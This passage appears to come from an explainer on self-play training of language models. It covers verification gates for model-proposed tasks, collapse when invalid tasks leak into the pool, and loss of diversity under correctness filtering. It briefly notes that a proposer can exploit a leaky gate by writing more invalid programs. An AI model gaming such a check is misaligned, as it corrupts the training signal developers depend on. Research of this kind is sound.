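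Pu and colleagues compare this with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which a judge with random errors still allows learning as long as J = 1 − FP − FN is positive. The gate admits every valid program, so its J is 1 − ε, and training collapsed with J at 0.6. But in the theory J describes verdicts on answers to a fixed set of questions, whereas here it describes verdicts on tasks that the policy writes. If four out of five proposed programs are invalid, a gate with ε = 0.40 produces a pool in which 62% of the tasks are invalid. The proposer can raise that share by writing a higher proportion of invalid programs.

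Delaying the leak did not make it safe. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then had a leak of 0.05. Accuracy kept up with the fully gated run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the fully gated run. The run with the same leak from the start reached 0.668, so some of this difference may be chance.

Without the gate, the self-consistency solver collapsed faster in Python when its proposer was grounded, which seems paradoxical. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree sooner. In the small language, however, the run with the ungrounded proposer ended with the lower accuracy. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference in speed is weak evidence for a general effect.

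The strict gate prevented collapse, but the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to another requirement, that tasks suit the solver's ability, rather than to the check for valid programs. Learning slowed after about 160 steps and stalled after about 440, once the model had exhausted the tasks already in the pool. The researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

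### Correct answers that become alike

Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't preserve variety. Suppose a model uses two valid methods equally often and gets the right answer 90% of the time with the first and 60% with the second. If developers use that check to keep only the right answers and retrain the model on them, the ratio of first-method to second-method attempts grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, the second method accounts for less than 2% of attempts. The model would then be worse at problems that only the second method can solve.

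Yi and colleagues cite a related proof by Ferbach and co-authors (2024) that repeatedly selecting outputs by an outside reward leads a model to produce only the highest-scoring kinds. Yi and colleagues saw signs of this in their own images, where the selecting network tended to reject digits in styles that were hard to generate and had no way to protect variety. To stop the easiest digits from taking over the training data, they had to select the best tenth of the images of each digit separately.
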